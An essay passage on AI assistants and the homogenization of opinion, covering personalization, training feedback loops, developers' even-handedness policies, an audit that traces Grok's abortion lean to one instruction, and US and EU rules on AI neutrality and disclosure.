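Answers can also become more alike while each one covers a wider range of views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes much of the apparent loss of diversity in training to longer answers, which combine points that an untrained model would have spread over several answers. Individual readers benefit from this, but if everyone gets the same long answer, people may still converge on the views it includes.

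### Personalization without an echo

Personalization makes the answers different users get less alike, and in the writing model by Thejaswi and colleagues, personalized assistants preserved more variety than shared ones. But a personalized assistant may only repeat what the user thinks. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with the range of opinions in online discussions and found that the answers covered fewer views when the model had information about the user's beliefs.

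A developer could try to adapt the assistant's language, examples and tone to each user while keeping the figures and the strongest opposing arguments the same. To check this, the developer could ask the assistant the same question with and without the user's profile and compare the claims in the two answers.

Personalization by group has a different risk. If the assistant knows only that the nurse is Catholic, it may assume she opposes assisted dying, though many Catholics do not. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model given only a label may exaggerate differences between groups. In the averaging model, such exaggeration can push people's opinions further apart than their innate opinions are. It is safer to rely on what the user has said, although the company must then store people's moral and religious views.

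### Leaving the verdict to the user

An assistant could also try to reduce its weight, b, on moral questions. If it refused to discuss assisted dying, b would be zero on that question, and the nurse would rely on her own convictions or her friends. But she would lose figures and arguments she might have wanted. A milder policy is to discuss the question without giving a verdict. This removes the explicit lean, but the assistant would still influence her through the considerations it chooses to mention.

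Another proposal is for the assistant to ask users for their own reasons first. This might keep reasons more varied, because the writers in Bhat's study stopped coming up with ideas once they had suggestions to judge. It would probably do less to protect users' positions, since people in the experiment by Becker and colleagues and in the large British persuasion trials recorded an answer first and still shifted. None of these experiments compared people who wrote down reasons first with people who did not, so the proposal still needs a direct test.

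Asking users for their views first could even backfire, because the assistant would learn what they want to hear. The nurse could instead write her reasons in a box that the assistant can't read until it has answered. The main drawback is the extra effort. Someone with ten minutes to answer a hospital consultation may skip the box or use a rival product that doesn't have one.

### Weakening the feedback loop

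Developers could weaken the feedback loop by giving less weight in training to text and ratings that earlier versions influenced. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, multiplying 100 users by the users' trust in the assistant (0.12) and the assistant's trust in the users (0.12) gave 1.44, above the lock-in threshold of 1. If the developer reduced the assistant's trust in users' stated beliefs to 0.08, the product would be 0.96, and new evidence could correct old errors again.

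To limit how much an assistant learns from text that assistants have influenced, developers must be able to recognize that text. The EU's AI Act may help, since it requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect. But a letter that someone writes herself after an assistant has persuaded her would carry no mark. Developers could also keep a panel of raters who seldom use assistants, though such people may become rare and were probably never typical. Retraining less often is simpler, and in the model by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, slow retraining made it possible to correct a majority's excess influence. However, the assistant would also adapt more slowly when people change their minds for good reasons.

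These measures mainly protect a society's ability to correct its errors. They do less to keep opinions varied, because in the models with fixed preferences, a shared assistant narrows differences even if nobody retrains it.

### Why even-handedness is the usual default

Most large developers have chosen some form of even-handedness. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them to have no agenda of their own and to describe the significant views fairly when a question has several. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares the assistant's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and by default not volunteer opinions on divisive ones, though Anthropic rejects false balance where the evidence is clear. When Meta released its Llama 4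 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to explain both sides of contentious issues.

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also test their models for political bias. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* criticizes these tests because their methods are opaque, they measure only liberal or conservative slant, and they don't include people's ratings of the answers. It proposes instead that the most neutral answer is the one that wins the most approval while both sides approve of it equally.

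The researchers tested this standard with 7,434 Americans on 20 issues. GPT-5.4 wrote answers from each side and a balanced answer with one paragraph per side. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer by GPT-5.4 | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
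| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

When a company replaces a one-sided answer with a balanced one, approval falls by about 0.06 among people on the side the old answer favoured and rises by about 0.21 among people on the other side. This gives a company that wants everyone as a customer a strong reason to choose balanced answers, which also spare it from defending a position of its own on euthanasia.

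Balanced answers do not satisfy everyone. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when a balanced answer replaced one from their own side, because many objected to including the other side at all. One participant insisted that school vouchers had only one side. People can also approve of an inaccurate answer, so the standard suits questions of value better than questions of fact, and the researchers chose their issues with this in mind.

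In the averaging models, an even-handed assistant keeps the average from drifting towards one side, but it may also strengthen convergence because people on both sides are willing to keep using it. The effect on differences depends on whether readers take a balanced answer as a middle position or as a list of arguments to choose from. A developer who wanted to preserve variety would have to measure how much users' opinions vary as well as their approval of the assistant.

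### One line in X's instructions

An assistant's position can depend on a single sentence in its instructions. X publishes the instructions for its "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues used these instructions to reproduce the feature on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. They ran each post five times and got three claims per answer, for a total of 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 classified each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

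When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. The support bias is the share of claims supporting a post when it is pro-life minus the share when it is pro-choice. The researchers estimated it at 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.38), where zero would mean equal support for both kinds of post.

X's instructions include four guidelines on what makes a good answer. Tsirtsis and colleagues removed each in turn and found that most of the bias came from one, which tells Grok to "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for being frank regardless of what others think). Adding this guideline to the other three raised the support bias by 0.20. Without it, the remaining bias was not statistically significant. Among the other guidelines, asking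 for context and backstory made the claims more neutral, while asking for scientific studies made them less neutral.

The audit covered one topic, the posts dated from 2016, and a model rather than people judged the claims. Nobody measured whether readers changed their minds. Still, the result shows how easily a company can move v, perhaps without meaning to. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and its author may have been thinking of something else. The full test took about 2,000 answers, which a small team can manage, but it was possible only because X publishes its instructions and the model is open to outside developers.

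### Neutrality as a condition of sale in the United States

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

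*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, explains how agencies should apply the order. New contracts must require compliance, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Sellers must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for the model's standing instructions and the results of bias tests. A seller that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own guidance for contracting officers in May.

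The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, has written a standard contract clause on AI. The March draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that their systems were unbiased, while the June draft required them to ensure it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the revised draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA issued its policy on 1 October, ahead of formal rulemaking, and incorporated some of the public comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The policy was due to take effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

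Critics disagree about whether these rules are too strong or too weak. The campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and three partner organizations asked the GSA to remove the neutrality provision from its draft. EPIC (2026) argued that an administration could press developers to suit its politics, because the draft did not define neutrality and let the government test models against its own benchmarks. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objected that the budget office's memo lets sellers evaluate themselves, sends users' complaints to the seller, and requires changes to existing contracts only where practicable. A coalition that included Hickok's organization had argued that Grok violated the order, but the government kept expanding its use of Grok.

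Both criticisms can be right, because a vague standard lets officials punish one company and overlook another. The X guideline, for example, produced a lean on abortion, but it expresses no partisan judgement, and a company could defend it as truth-seeking. Since X also publishes the guideline, the company could argue that users can readily see it.

The order could affect the assistants that the public uses even though it does not regulate them, because a developer may find it cheaper to train one model for everyone than a separate one for the government.

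### Risk and disclosure rules in the European Union

European law relies more on documentation, disclosure and risk management. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, with duties for providers of general-purpose models starting in August 2025. These providers must document how they trained and tested their models. If a model exceeds a computing-power threshold, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents.

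Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that an assistant could slant millions of posts without breaking the EU's AI rules. It is unclear whether providers have to test for such a slant or disclose it. The EU AI Act classifies systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, but a tool for polishing posts is not intended for that purpose. The duty to tell readers that AI generated or altered a text applies only to texts that inform the public on matters of public interest. Even those are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

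The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to civic discourse and elections. They must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. These duties apply to X and therefore to the Grok features within it. They apply to a standalone assistant only if it, or its search function, counts as a platform or search engine. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a court would treat biased editing as a systemic risk, because a slanted post isn't necessarily false or illegal.

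The gap may be narrower than they suggest. They acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble counts harmful bias that poses risks to societies as a systemic risk, and that the law could cover biased editing if there were evidence that it affects public opinion or voting. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation as a risk that providers of the most powerful models should assess. But a slight, unintended lean is a weak case of manipulation, so companies have little legal reason to look for it.

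Enforcement is also a problem. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that all platforms had withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to fund an independent body for researchers' access to data.

### Who should choose the position?

Every rule leaves someone in charge of v, including rules that appear to be only about procedure.

| Measure | Who chooses the assistant's position | What it could change |
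|---|---|---|
| Mandatory neutrality | Officials who define and test neutrality | v, for many assistants at once |
| Disclosure of instructions and tests | The company, in public view | v, if customers or critics object |
| Outside audits | The company, under a standard that others set | v, where auditors find a lean |
| Researcher access to data | The company | Nothing directly, but it would allow others to measure b and the spread |
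| Public input into principles | The participants, and whoever selects them and frames the questions | v |
| Public or national assistants | A government or public institution | v for its users, and the sameness of answers across countries |

Requiring assistants to be neutral does the most to prevent a company from steering opinion, but it gives the same power to the state. A government that slanted every assistant in the same direction would shift average opinion as far as a company with a monopoly could. The rule would also make rival assistants more alike, although their differences currently add little variety. It would not keep people's opinions diverse either, because they would still share a source, even if that source were neutral.

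Disclosing an assistant's instructions lets more people object to a lean in its answers, because journalists, rivals and researchers can trace the lean to its cause, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did. Disclosure is unlikely to work by warning users, since general warnings about bias had no detectable effect in the experiments on persuasion and slanted autocomplete. Audits are still necessary, because instructions reveal little about what a model learned in training. An audit could report separate results for approval from both sides, coverage of views and the effect of each instruction, rather than one official neutrality score. Disclosure with independent audits is a better first step than a neutrality mandate because it does not require settling on a single correct position.

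Neither can show whether people's opinions are converging. To measure this, researchers would need to link assistant use to repeated surveys of the same people, with their consent. Conversations about abortion, religion or assisted dying are sensitive, so access would need strict privacy rules. The Digital Services Act offers a model, but its access rules would have to cover assistants as well as platforms.

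Public input would give users some say over v. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model, then trained one on the result. The organizers favoured principles with support across different groups of opinion, which gives the principles legitimacy but tends to exclude the values on which people disagree. Wu and Bodhwani similarly warn that a collective constitution may not preserve the full range of disagreement. To protect variety, the process would also have to record the minority's principles and let users choose an assistant that follows them.

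Apertus, a publicly funded model that Swiss public universities released in September 2025, is open for anyone to inspect and adapt. A hospice, a church or a minority-language newspaper could use such a model to build an assistant whose position it sets itself, which would make answers less alike within a country as well as between countries. A single official assistant would make answers more alike if it became dominant, and the government could then choose the answers its citizens get about its own policies. Public money is therefore more likely to preserve variety if it pays for open models that many institutions can adapt than if it pays for one national assistant.
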